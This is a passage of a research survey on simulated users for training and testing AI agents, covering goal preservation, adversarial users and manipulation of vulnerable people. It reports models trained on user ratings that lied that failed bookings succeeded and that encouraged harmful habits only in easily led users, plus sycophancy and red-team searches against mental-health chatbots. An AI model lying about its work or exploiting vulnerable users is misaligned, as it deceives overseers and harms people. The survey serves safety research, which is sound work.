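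### Requiring goal preservation

A conversation can look entirely human and still be impossible to complete. Goal-preservation checks, such as StressSim's validity rule, therefore test whether the simulated user gives the agent what it needs.

Shim and colleagues add two checks to their tracker of what the customer has conveyed. A verifier stops a customer who has said everything from leaving while the agent still has to act or is waiting for a confirmation. After the conversation, a language model reads the whole dialogue, and the program replaces the dialogue if it left something out. On MultiWOZ, between 89.9% and 98.0% of dialogues with customers who combined two difficult habits passed this last check at the first attempt, compared with 97.8% for cooperative customers.

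*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) revives the agenda of older rule-based simulators. The user's goals sit in a stack, which a language model can change only through a few operations. If the agent asks for an order number, the model pushes that need onto the top of the stack and removes it once the user has answered. A separate step then writes the user's message, with the top item as the immediate concern and the rest still visible. ARGUS is not an adversarial simulator, but its design would suit one, because the adversary could control the timing and wording of messages while the stack kept the user's goal intact.

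With the largest Qwen model tested as the user, the stack raised a score for faithful behaviour from 73.1% to 91.3% on retail tasks, and the agent's success rose from 50.4% to 64.4%. On airline tasks the behaviour score rose from 75.1% to 87.0%, but the agent's success fell from 47.2% to 42.4%. The same Qwen model also played the agent and judged the behaviour, so the scores may be biased towards its own habits. Zheng and colleagues argue that the agent's success is a poor measure of a simulator, because a user who reveals a constraint too soon or invents a helpful detail makes the agent succeed. A check on goal preservation therefore has to cover the conversation as well as the final database. The stack's main drawback is that it adds a step to every turn, so the team trained smaller models to do the same job.

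Rewarding a simulator for goal preservation can make it disclose the request early again, because pasting the whole request into the first message is the surest way to convey it. Gul and colleagues guard against this by showing the simulator a vaguer version of the request than the one the judge checks against.

The requirement also removes some real situations. People forget details, change their minds and give up, and an agent trained only with customers who eventually supply everything gets no practice at ending a conversation well when the customer doesn't. Shim and colleagues left out eight tasks in which the right action was to transfer the customer to a human, because their agents transferred difficult customers so often that the researchers could not have evaluated those tasks meaningfully. Implausible users can still meet the requirement, since a customer who gives their name and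 later denies it has supplied all the information. Excluding that customer takes a separate check for contradictions or a penalty for improbable behavior.

### Rare real people

All of these constraints treat unusual behaviour as suspect, but some real users behave unusually. The customer in the example who denies their own name may have placed the order under a former surname, or may be calling about a parent's account. A filter that excludes such people from the worst case prevents the agent from learning to serve them, and they may be the customers it serves worst.

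Only 80.2% of the real conversations that Gul and colleagues examined passed their full test for a valid simulation. The rest failed for faults such as repeating an earlier message or leaving out part of the request. Some of these failures were probably the judges' mistakes, but people do repeat themselves and leave things out. All the real conversations passed as human, since only one of the three detectors had to classify them that way. A filter that required all three to agree would probably have rejected some of them.

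Fine-tuned simulators can stop representing unusual users even before any filter is applied. When Zhu and colleagues increased their training data from 40,000 sessions to 160,000, the simulator's phrases became less varied because it had come to favor common patterns over rare ones. DIAL restored most of that variety. A penalty for improbable behavior based on the model before DIAL would have been too high for users who spoke in less common ways.

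One reply is to count how often a behaviour appears in the logs instead of using a model's estimate of its likelihood. For the customer who withholds a date, a thousand conversations would be enough to estimate a rate of 13.5% to within about two percentage points. The denied name is much harder to measure. If a behaviour never appears in N conversations, its true rate is probably below 3/N, so a developer would need about 490,000 conversations without any cases to confirm that the denied name is rarer than one in 163,000. Gul and colleagues had 199,249 conversations left after cleaning a public collection of more than three million, and could expect to find one or two cases at that rate. Logs also omit people who gave up on the service before they were recorded. A developer who cannot measure a rate can still cap the penalty at the value for the lowest rate that the logs support.

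The choice of real conversations for comparison also matters. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has an auditor continue real sessions. It compares the realism of each continuation with that of the original session, so the auditor is not penalised for oddities already in the original. The comparison set of 30 real sessions includes ten in which the AI model misbehaved, because otherwise misbehaviour would mark a session as an audit. A developer of shop agents could likewise include angry, confused and barely literate customers among the discriminator's real examples.

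People can also review what the filter rejected. Suppose it rejects 2,000 conversations, and staff who deal with customers read a random 100 and find 12 that a real person could have produced. Then about 240 of the rejected conversations were probably plausible, and the 12 will suggest which kinds of customer are missing. Reviewers should see the customer's assigned goal and judge whether someone with that goal could behave this way. Asking them which of two conversations is real would be less reliable, since people in Wang and colleagues' chat experiment picked the simulated message more often than the real one. If the reviewers judge that the customer who denies their own name is plausible, the developer can add a fixed version of that customer to the training set, with the old surname on the order and no penalty for improbability.

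## Does training against harder users produce better agents?

Training against harder users has not reliably produced agents that serve those users better. Bao and colleagues ran the clearest test, using a shop agent that learned to go ahead without a customer's "yes". They also trained copies of the agent with customers it could only partly hear, then tested every copy with every kind of customer.

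A language model writes the customer's reply, and a program then replaces sentences with an "inaudible" marker at a rate of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. The opening message always gets through. The simulated customer doesn't know what the agent missed, and the task, reward and training method stay the same. Telling a simulated customer to be vague would be a less controlled test because it would also change what the customer wants and how they behave.

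The table gives the percentage of τ²-bench retail tasks that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent completed.

| Customers in training | Tested with no masking | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 |
| No masking | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 |
| Masked at 0.2 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 |
| Masked at 0.4 | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Mixture of the three rates | 51.0 | 44.1 | 43.1 |
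| Rate rising from 0 to 0.4 | 52.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |

The agent trained with clear customers lost 12.7 points when the masking rate rose to 0.4. Training with masked customers did not clearly improve scores at that rate. The two agents trained at a fixed masking rate scored one and two points lower than the first agent at 0.4, and seven to nine points lower with clear customers. The agents trained with the mixture and the rising rate scored one or two points higher at 0.4, well within the noise. Each figure comes from only 34 tasks, attempted three times, and scores often varied by five points or more between rounds of testing.

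Such a noisy test could miss a modest benefit. But the researchers also compared the agents at four stages of training and at all three masking rates, for a total of 24 comparisons between fixed-rate masking and no masking. Fixed-rate masking did worse in 22 of them and averaged 7.2 points lower across all 24.

Results were more mixed on ToolWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction bookings. The 4-billion-parameter agents trained with masking were 0.2 to 3.2 points ahead at a masking rate of 0.4, but this is weak evidence of a gain because three runs of a single configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. The mixture clearly hurt the 2-billion-parameter model, lowering its success by about 11 points with clear customers and 12 with masked ones.

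### Why practice did not help

Asking too few questions doesn't seem to explain the agents' results, at least on ToolWOZ. When Bao and colleagues warned the agent that replies might be incomplete, it asked questions five times as often after a masked message, but its success hardly changed.

They also took 150 booking conversations and continued each one in several ways from a point where the masking seemed to have removed a detail. Restoring the customer's full reply raised the average reward by 11.0 points. Asking the customer to repeat the reply once recovered 41% of that gain, while asking for a repeat after every masked message recovered only 12%. A later check found that only 105 of the conversations had correct labels, and in those the single request recovered 25%.

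On τ²-bench, Bao and colleagues could trace what happened to lost order numbers, names and addresses. An agent trained at 0.4 asked about a lost detail 76% of the time, and nearly all of those requests succeeded. Lost identifiers explained only about one point of the 12.7-point drop. They conclude that the agent asks enough questions but doesn't know which part of the task is still unresolved. Their evidence is suggestive, since telling the agent which booking fields were missing also recovered little of the lost performance.

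The agent trained with masking at 0.4 learned a kind of caution and got customers to say more in each turn. Clear customers produced 28.7 sentences per conversation with this agent, compared with 19.1 with the agent trained without masking, and the conversations had no more turns. This protects against a lost sentence, but real customers would have to say more even when no sentences are lost.

### Credit for individual turns

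Part of the problem may be how training assigns credit. In a masked conversation, success depends partly on whether the lost sentence mattered. Plain GRPO gives every message in an attempt the same credit, so when an attempt fails, it penalizes even a sensible question that came too late to help.

Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO (state-grouped policy optimisation), has the agent write a private note before each action. The note records what the task needs, what is missing and what the agent has tried. The training program finds turns in different attempts whose notes describe the same situation, then compares what followed. A turn's credit is

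A + (G − average G in the same situation) / σ,

where A is the ordinary GRPO credit for the whole attempt and σ is the spread of rewards across all attempts at the task. G is the final reward multiplied by 0.95 for every turn still to come, so a quicker success counts for more. The program limits the second term to between −3 and 3.

If four of eight attempts succeed, σ is 0.5 and the ordinary credit is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Three attempts reach a point where the agent has found a restaurant but doesn't know the day. One asks for the day and finishes four turns later, another asks and finishes eight turns later, and the third books without asking and fails. Their values of G are 0.81, 0.66 and 0, which average 0.49. The two questions earn credits of about 1.64 and 1.34, while the booking gets −1.99, about twice its ordinary penalty.

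On ToolWOZ, with customers masked at a rate of 0.4, the 2-billion-parameter agent reached 76.8% with STAGPO and 72.0% with GRPO. Both had trained at that rate, so the comparison shows the value of finer credit assignment but not of harder customers. Bao and colleagues also list individual runs, which allow a better comparison. In the table, every agent starts from the same brief fine-tuning on 33 of its own conversations, and every test masks the customer at 0.4.

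| Agent and training method | Trained with clear customers | Trained with customers masked at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, GRPO | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| 2 billion parameters, STAGPO | 72.9 | 76.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, GRPO | 80.6 | 77.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, STAGPO | 80.8 | 81.5 |

Training against harder customers lowered success by 4.6 and 3.4 points under GRPO, but raised it by 3.9 and 0.7 points under STAGPO. This suggests that difficult conversations can be useful if training identifies which messages helped. The evidence is limited, because each figure comes from one to three runs, and the three runs that averaged 62.5 ranged from 55.8 to 69.6. For the larger model, STAGPO also did almost as well when trained with clear customers.

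On τ²-bench, masked training raised STAGPO's score at 0.4 by 11.4 points for the smaller model and 3.1 for the larger, in single runs tested on 24 tasks. STAGPO needs the initial fine-tuning. Without it, the smaller agent scored 67.1% on ToolWOZ, below GRPO's 72.0%, probably because the agent's notes were too inconsistent to group.

The program masks sentence positions at random instead of having an adversary choose them, so it is as likely to remove a thank-you as an order number. Omissions chosen to hurt the agent might give it more relevant practice, or they might remove so much that it learns even less. The marker also makes the task easier by revealing that something is missing, whereas a person who forgets to mention a date leaves no such sign. The study is therefore good evidence that difficulty alone doesn't make practice useful, but it doesn't show whether worst-case training works.

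### A study that found a gain

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that training agents in imperfect conditions helps. Their method, NoisyAgent, makes some simulated users ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded without changing what they want. It also makes some of the agent's tools fail, or return results that are incomplete, misleading or padded with irrelevant detail.

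NoisyAgent trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, then tested them with a different model playing the user. Across six kinds of noisy task, these models beat models trained with the same learning algorithm without noise by 1.25 to 7 points. They still led by 0.5 to 3 points when the test had no noise.

NoisyAgent introduces difficulty differently from Bao and colleagues' study. Training begins without noise. The agent makes 64 attempts at each task, and at most half of them ever become noisy. The program scores each attempt, noisy or clean, only against others of the same kind, so a good message doesn't lose credit because the user was confusing. The noise increases only when the agent's success rate in noisy attempts comes within five points of its rate in clean ones. The coding agent in EAU similarly waited for the policy to succeed before making training harder.

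The researchers removed parts of this design in turn and tested the smaller model on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full NoisyAgent | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Noise of fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |

Training with noise in every attempt produced worse agents than training without noise, even when the test was noisy. This setup is the closest to Bao and colleagues' fixed masking rates, so both studies are evidence that constant difficulty is a poor way to train.

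Bao and colleagues' results on mixtures and gradual increases conflict with NoisyAgent's, possibly because the designs differ. Bao and colleagues raised the masking rate on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the agent was doing, and they removed information, while NoisyAgent mostly obscured it. NoisyAgent also scores noisy and clean attempts separately, which may matter for the same reason that STAGPO's comparisons do. Trying NoisyAgent's schedule on masked customers would be a simple way to test these explanations, but nobody has done it.

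The users may also account for little of the gain. Chen and colleagues never separate user noise from tool noise in these tests, so much of the gain could come from better handling of broken tools. Several of them helped create AgentNoiseBench, the noisy benchmark, which divides noise into user and tool problems just as their training does. The agent was therefore tested on the same sort of noise it was trained on. On noisy retail tasks, it also wrote about twice as much as the ordinary agent, which real customers may not welcome.

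NoisyAgent isn't worst-case training either, because its schedule responds to the agent's progress but nothing learns which kind of noise does the most damage. Some of its benefit could come from variety alone, which was enough to improve transfer in LOGIGEN's temperature experiment. Persona Policies, a project mentioned in *MIMESIS*, comes closer. It searches for humanlike user behaviors without changing the task, and agents trained on the resulting conversations reportedly became more robust. StressSim's search is more clearly adversarial, but nobody has trained an agent on what it finds.

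### An earlier experiment with varied users

Researchers wanted varied simulated users before they began building them from language models. Keizer, Dockes and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation*, trained simulated restaurant customers with a discriminator, hoping to make them both realistic and varied. "Adversarial" in the title refers to the contest between the simulated customers and the discriminator.

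One study trained five policies on each of seven user simulators and tested every policy on all seven. Four of the simulators were trained with a discriminator, two were trained in the usual way to predict recorded users, and one was agenda-based. Policies from the best discriminator-trained simulator succeeded in 82.9% of dialogues overall, compared with 74.6% for the best conventionally trained one. Policies from the agenda-based simulator had the highest success rate, at 85.9%.

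Most of the 8.3-point gain came from the agenda-based simulator, which accounts for half of the overall figure. The two sets of policies scored 88.7% and 72.7% on that simulator, but were almost level on the six neural simulators, at 77.2% and 76.4%. Keizer and colleagues warn that the agenda-based simulator can get stuck in a loop, which may exaggerate differences between policies.

They then recruited people for 613 spoken conversations with three versions of the system. People reported getting all the information they wanted in 88.2% of conversations with the discriminator version, 86.6% with the conventional one and 88.5% with the agenda-based one. The difference between the first two is 1.6 points, with a margin of error of about 6.4. The discriminator version may have a small real benefit, but the gap was much smaller with people than the simulators had suggested.

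The best discriminator-trained simulator was much worse than the conventional ones at predicting what recorded users did next. Its behaviour was more varied, which may have helped the policies trained with it. Two other discriminator-trained simulators predicted users far better but produced the weakest policies in the study. A simulator can evidently train good policies without accurately imitating the people in the data, at least when those policies are tested on other simulators.

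### Realistic users instead of hard ones

An alternative to training against harder users is to train against more realistic ones, however difficult they turn out to be. This approach has better evidence from real people. In Suh and colleagues' writing study, people preferred the assistant trained on a fine-tuned user model to the untrained assistant. They also chose it over the assistant trained on a role-playing model in 57.3% of direct comparisons (95% confidence interval 53.4% to 61.1%).

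The realistic user was also harder to satisfy, since the untrained assistant scored lower with it than with the role-playing user. The human result therefore can't show whether realism or difficulty produced the better assistant.

Some of the study's other training users help separate the two. One role-playing user began with a real person's opening message, and another had a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient one. Suh and colleagues tested all the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist for a good answer. The untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of the checklist items. Training raised this to 53.6% with the plain role-playing user, 56.6% with the real opening message, 57.7% with the personas and 61.5% with the fine-tuned user.

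Training the assistant with hand-written personas gave more than half of the improvement that came from training it with a user model fine-tuned on real messages. In head-to-head comparisons, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user model beat the one trained with personas 58.5% of the time. People never tried the persona-trained assistant, so it is unclear whether its advantage over the one trained with plain role-play would hold outside the benchmark.

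The benefit of realism also depended on the task. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned user led the one trained on plain role-play by 12.9 points in creative writing, but had no significant lead in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that a task with a correct answer depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user. A shop agent's task falls between the two, because there is a correct order but only the customer can supply the details.

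A more capable role-playing model did not substitute for human data, as increasing its size from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters brought no significant gain. Larger fine-tuned user models did help, raising the assistant's checklist score from 60.7% with 7 billion parameters to 64.8% with 32 billion.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller advantage. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users and scored it on WildBench. The assistant satisfied 28.8% of the checklist items before training, 39.8% after training with a prompted user, 40.6% with a fine-tuned user, and 41.1% with a fine-tuned user that also wrote private thoughts and ratings. Training with any of these users raised the score by at least 11 percentage points, and the choice of user changed it by at most 1.3.

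The advantage may be smaller partly because every conversation in this study, including those with the prompted user, began with a real person's message. That change alone made a three-point difference in Suh and colleagues' tests. The assistants and rewards also differed, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

Naous and colleagues also used the simulated user's private ratings as the reward, instead of a separate judge model. The assistant then scored 41.4%, and training took less than half as much computation. An adversarial user couldn't replace the judge in this way, because its ratings would be unreliable.

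Training with a poor simulated user can produce a worse agent than training with none. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* includes an agent trained on fixed conversation histories, with no simulated user replying to it. In document editing, this agent scored 33.8, well above the 26.1 of the agent trained with an off-the-shelf user and close to the score of the agent trained with a user fine-tuned on a larger model's imitation of people. In mathematics, training with a simulated user did help. The fixed-history agent reached 85.0% accuracy, 4.3 points below the agent trained with the off-the-shelf user. The difference between the agents trained with the off-the-shelf and fine-tuned users was too small to distinguish from the variation between repeats.

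MIMESIS is a simulated user that is both realistic and difficult. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 with unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. The gain ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 points depending on the test user.

The simulator had learned from real conversations, and its developers also trained it to display 13 kinds of awkward behaviour they had found in those conversations. It might judge an answer by a standard it never mentioned, add requirements after the agent had made progress, refuse to clarify a request, or contradict itself. In practice sessions for this part of the training, however, the developers assigned an awkward behaviour to two thirds of the simulated customers, and the mix did not match how often real people showed each one.

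The reward for these sessions put little weight on keeping to the facts of the task. It gave 40% of the marks for showing the assigned behaviour, 30% for good timing, 20% for naturalness and 10% for consistency with the scenario. A simulated customer could therefore score 90% while ignoring its own order history, so goal preservation would need a stricter rule.

MIMESIS differs from GPT-5.5 in both its human data and its awkward behaviour, so the agents' gains don't show which of the two mattered. Training an agent with a version of MIMESIS that never learned the 13 behaviours would help separate their effects. The developers further improved the result, to 31.1, with the same simulated user by turning its private thoughts and reactions into short coaching notes on the agent's replies. These notes gave the agent more to learn from than a single score. STAGPO's results also suggest that what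 an agent learns from a difficult conversation depends heavily on the feedback it gets.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair experiment would train copies of one agent on the same tasks with four simulated users: an off-the-shelf assistant playing the customer, a model fine-tuned on real customers, the same fine-tuned model with difficulties added at random, and the fine-tuned model optimised to make the agent fail while still behaving like a plausible customer. The second and third users would differ only in difficulty, and the third and fourth mainly in whether the difficulty targeted the agent's weaknesses.

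The random difficulties would need to be about as hard as the adversary's. Otherwise, training against the adversary might produce a better or worse agent simply because the training was harder. One way to match them is to adjust the random difficulties until the untrained agent succeeds equally often with both users.

Every agent would need the same training algorithm and the same reward, from a check that the user can't influence. Since masked customers helped under STAGPO and hurt under GRPO, the whole experiment would be worth running with both algorithms. The two difficult users should also appear in the same share of conversations, because NoisyAgent's agent did so badly when every attempt was noisy.

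A comparison at equal computation has to count the computation used to build the adversary. If training the adversary takes 5,000 conversations, the agents trained without one should get equivalent extra practice. Researchers would also need several runs of each agent and tests at more than one stage of training. In Bao and colleagues' exploratory study of small and large simulated customers, each agent's early advantage with its own training partner had disappeared after eight passes through the tasks.

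The test users should be new to all the agents. They could include simulated customers built on other models, and a new adversary trained against each finished agent to estimate its worst-case score. They should also include real people, where possible with their own requests, because volunteers following a script may be more patient than customers seeking a refund.

That last test would be expensive. If two agents complete about 60% and 65% of tasks, researchers need roughly 1,500 human conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An overall average could also hide the benefit that worst-case training is meant to provide, so researchers should also report results separately for the customers each agent serves worst. If these customers make up a tenth of the public, researchers using ordinary recruitment would need about 15,000 conversations per agent to detect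 the same five-point gain among them. Recruiting such customers directly would be far cheaper.

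## Does a worst-case user protect people who can be manipulated?

A worst-case user protects people from manipulation only if manipulating them lowers the policy's score, and manipulation often raises it. In the earlier shop example, the developer could eliminate trick B by adding a customer on whom it failed. But if a trick works on nearly all real people, no plausible user would expose it.

Flattery may be such a trick. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot talking to a user who revises every belief exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user can spiral into a delusion if the chatbot keeps agreeing. Limiting the chatbot to true statements doesn't prevent the spiral, because the chatbot can still select facts that support what the user already suspects. The model isn't evidence about people, but it suggests that adding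 more rational users to the plausible set might not be enough.

Training on real people's reactions still rewards a model for pleasing them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model trained partly to earn "Love" reactions began to overuse the phrase "bye, sending love!". The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version trained with the most weight on those reactions.

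### Models that single out gameable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to earn high ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model learned to imitate its highest-rated conversations and avoid its lowest-rated ones.

In one task, the model had to book a flight, hotel or event with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and gave lower ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This lie works equally well on careful and careless users, so a worst-case user wouldn't discourage it, but checking the booking database would.

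In another task, users discussed problems such as drinking, gambling or theft with a chatbot therapist. Some users, called "gameable", rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged the habit, while the others preferred sound advice. Background notes described the gameable users as easily led and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and to advise the rest properly. It still did so when the notes did not say who was easily led, so other differences between the users were enough for the model to tell them apart.

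The targeting was hard to detect and prevent. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some tasks, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and started talking customers out of booking.

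The study simulated all its users and ratings, so it doesn't show how often real feedback would have this effect. It used ordinary training on average ratings, with no adversarial user. An adversary might not have helped, as an invented example shows. In the example, the reward is the user's rating out of 10, and harm is measured separately, also from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Gameable user's rating | Resistant user's rating | Lowest rating | Greatest harm to either user |
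|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with both | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Flatters both | 9 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Flatters only the gameable user | 9 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

If the policy has to treat both users alike, the worst-case standard favours honesty, because the resistant user rates flattery 2. But a policy that can recognise the resistant user can be honest with that user and flatter the manipulable one, which raises its lowest rating to 7. This targeted policy also has the highest average rating and no regret. An adversary trained against it would play the resistant user, who rates it 7, rather than the manipulable user, who rates it 9, so the developer would see only good advice during training.

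An adversary that plays one user at a time can reveal unequal treatment only if someone compares the conversations. A developer could test for it by sending the same request twice, once with signs that the user is vulnerable and once without, and comparing the advice.

### Larger models and subtler cues

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) extended the experiment to 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were gameable. One language model predicted each user's satisfaction, which served as the reward, and another rated how harmful each reply was. The researchers also rated 150 replies, and the second model's ratings agreed with theirs almost as well as their ratings agreed with each other.

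They measured how much more harmful each model's replies were to gameable users than to other users. In therapy conversations, this gap was smaller for larger models, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and the gap. When a general-purpose chatbot advised people who were considering a harmful act for the first time, the gap was larger for larger models, with a correlation of +0.81.

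The therapy task stated the user's vulnerability, while the advice task left the model to infer it from a validation-seeking writing style. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the general-purpose chatbot that it was a therapist, the link between model size and greater targeting disappeared. The results came close to those of the therapy task only after the researchers also stated the vulnerability and removed the difference in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle signs of vulnerability.

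Testing before training would not have identified the risky models. Three Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters began the therapy task with no difference in harm between the two groups, but the 4-billion-parameter model later developed a large one. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, so safety training seems to have protected the larger chat models. All 11 models are small and old by current standards, and the trend with size may not continue.

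### Recommenders that change what people want

A recommender can also raise its score by making people easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied this with simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. The simulation made users' choices more predictable when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting them toward those tastes.

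They judged each recommender's selections by three sets of tastes: the user's tastes at the time, the user's original tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. The last is a rough stand-in for how tastes would change without a recommender. The table gives the total value by each measure.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
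|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises all three measures over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement scored highest on that measure, but its selections had no value when judged by the users' original tastes. An adversarial user model rewarded for lowering engagement would tend to simulate users whose tastes are hard to change. The users whose tastes had changed most could look like the best served.

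When Carroll and colleagues trained a simulated recommender on all three measures, engagement fell by about 30%, but tastes stayed much closer to the two reference points. The method still worked when they trained the recommender on a user model learned from recorded choices, without access to the true rules for how tastes change. However, they designed the simulation to reward changing people's tastes, and real tastes are more complicated. They also warn that scoring recommendations only by original tastes would reward a system for keeping people as they are. Fixing a user's tastes before the session, one way to stop an adversary from controlling the score, has the same drawback.

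### The lowest-scoring user and the most-harmed user

"Worst case" can mean either the lowest-scoring user, who minimises the policy's expected return J(π, u), or the most-harmed user, who maximises H(π, u), a measure of how much worse off the policy leaves that person. They are the same person if harm is the reward with its sign reversed, which is roughly true when a shop agent gets an order wrong. But when the reward is a rating or engagement, the most-harmed user may give the policy its highest score, as the gameable user does in the example.

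H therefore has to come from somewhere other than the reward. A developer could then look for the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min over u of J(π, u) − λ · max over u of H(π, u) ],

where λ sets how much harm counts against the score. With λ at 0.5, the honest policy in the example scores 4, the policy that flatters both users scores −2, and the targeted policy scores 3. Honesty wins whenever λ is above 0.375. At zero, the objective is the ordinary worst case again, and the targeted policy wins.

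Measuring harm also requires a baseline. Some people in distress will get worse whatever a chatbot does, and an adversary rewarded for any decline would simulate them, just as it would simulate the impossible customer. One solution, similar to regret, is to define harm as the person's expected wellbeing after talking to a careful reference assistant minus their expected wellbeing after talking to the policy being tested.

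The measure must also account for who the person is. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates advice from 1 to 7 by how likely it is to harm a particular user. Advice to take on major debt gets a 7 if the user has no income. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* that validation and empathy are usually helpful but can reinforce the mechanisms of a mental illness.

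### How to train the adversary

An adversary that looks for the most-harmed user could be trained by the usual alternation, with a different reward:

1. Build the user model from evidence about vulnerable people. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) bases its scenarios on 18 reported cases of harm involving AI, and Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, use 516 psychotherapy cases.
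2. Freeze the policy and train the user model to increase H, with a penalty for improbable behaviour. As with the score, the measurement of harm has to come from outside the user model.
3. Freeze the user model and train the policy on its ordinary task, subtracting λ times the harm from its reward. Include resistant and ordinary users too, or the policy may learn to treat everyone as fragile.
4. Repeat, then test the finished policy with a new adversary and a different judge of harm.

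Simulation matters here for ethical reasons as well as cost. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses simulated participants with set levels of resistance, partly because researchers can prompt a model to behave more adversarially with them than would be acceptable with real people. The same simulators could also help someone build a manipulative system, a risk Zhu and colleagues warn about for realistic user models like their mental-health simulator.

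### Searches for vulnerable simulated users

Researchers have built parts of this procedure, mostly to test mental-health and companion chatbots. Weilnhammer and colleagues' system, SIM-VAIL, combines five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with six aims, such as seeking validation or help with a risky plan. A Claude model played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations in total. The researchers instructed it to stay in character while trying to draw out a harmful response.

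The chatbots' concerning behaviour was most severe with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. The chatbots showed significantly less of it with psychologically healthy users who had the same six aims, so the harm depended on the user as well as the chatbot. This was a stress test with a prompted adversary, and the chatbots were not retrained.

Twenty-seven clinicians checked the realism and the harm scores. They rated 80% of the exchanges they reviewed as broadly plausible or genuine. Their harm ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's and at only 0.41 with each other's. The judge therefore agreed with a clinician about as well as another clinician would, but the harm score is a noisy measure to optimise against.

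Telling a simulated user to be adversarial may not expose many more failures. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the rate of detected failures was 35.9% without such guidance and 39.8% with it, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference, −3.7 to 12.0 percentage points, includes zero.

Searching for damaging behaviour has produced larger effects. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) gave a simulated patient six moves, such as seeking validation, showing resistance or revealing a crisis. A tree search tried sequences of these moves and favoured those that led to more severe failures. Across three open-source mental-health chatbots, the search found 67 distinct paths to failure, while choosing moves at random found 29 with the same amount of computation. The chatbots had responded appropriately to 85% to 92% of direct statements about suicide,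 but all three missed indirect hints spread over several messages.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to searching for the most-harmed user. Its search uses 58 client profiles and covers 28 kinds of harm, combining seven categories, such as blaming the client or encouraging dependence, with four roles the chatbot can play in causing harm. If a conversation does too little harm, a language model rewrites the client's approach, up to five times. Across eight chatbots, the first attempts succeeded in 52.9% to 87.3% of cases, and the full search in 91.4% to 99.7%.

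Those success rates are less alarming than they look. A conversation counted as a success if it scored at least 2 out of 5 for severity, and the search stopped once it reached that score, so it often found a mild failure rather than the worst one. In one example of a 2, a client claims that overdosing isn't really dangerous, and the chatbot asks why they feel that way without correcting them. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, also played the client, rewrote the approach and judged the harm, so the search could exploit the model's errors.

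*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) measured harm as a change in the user. Simulated patients completed standard questionnaires before and after talking to popular characters on Character.AI, a role-playing chatbot service. Counting any increase, depression scores rose in 34.4% of conversations in one chat style and 44.8% in another, and delusion scores rose in more than 90% in both. With one character, a domineering chief executive, depression scores rose in every conversation in one of the two styles, but by a clinically meaningful amount in only 29.2%.

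The researchers did not include a comparison with a careful assistant or with no conversation, so some of the simulated patients might have got worse anyway. The patients also reported their own symptoms, and relying on those reports would be unsafe with an optimised adversary. The researchers then added a safeguard that monitored conversations and advised the character, and in two high-risk settings it eliminated clinically meaningful increases in depression. They could update the safeguard using conversations that had gone badly, but they did not train the simulated patients to defeat it.

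The plausibility of simulated users remains a weak point in this research. *DelusionEval* (2026) notes that earlier tests of how chatbots respond to delusions did not use data from real conversations between users and chatbots. Finding a harmful exchange with a simulated patient doesn't show how many real people would have a similar one.

### Training on a measure of harm

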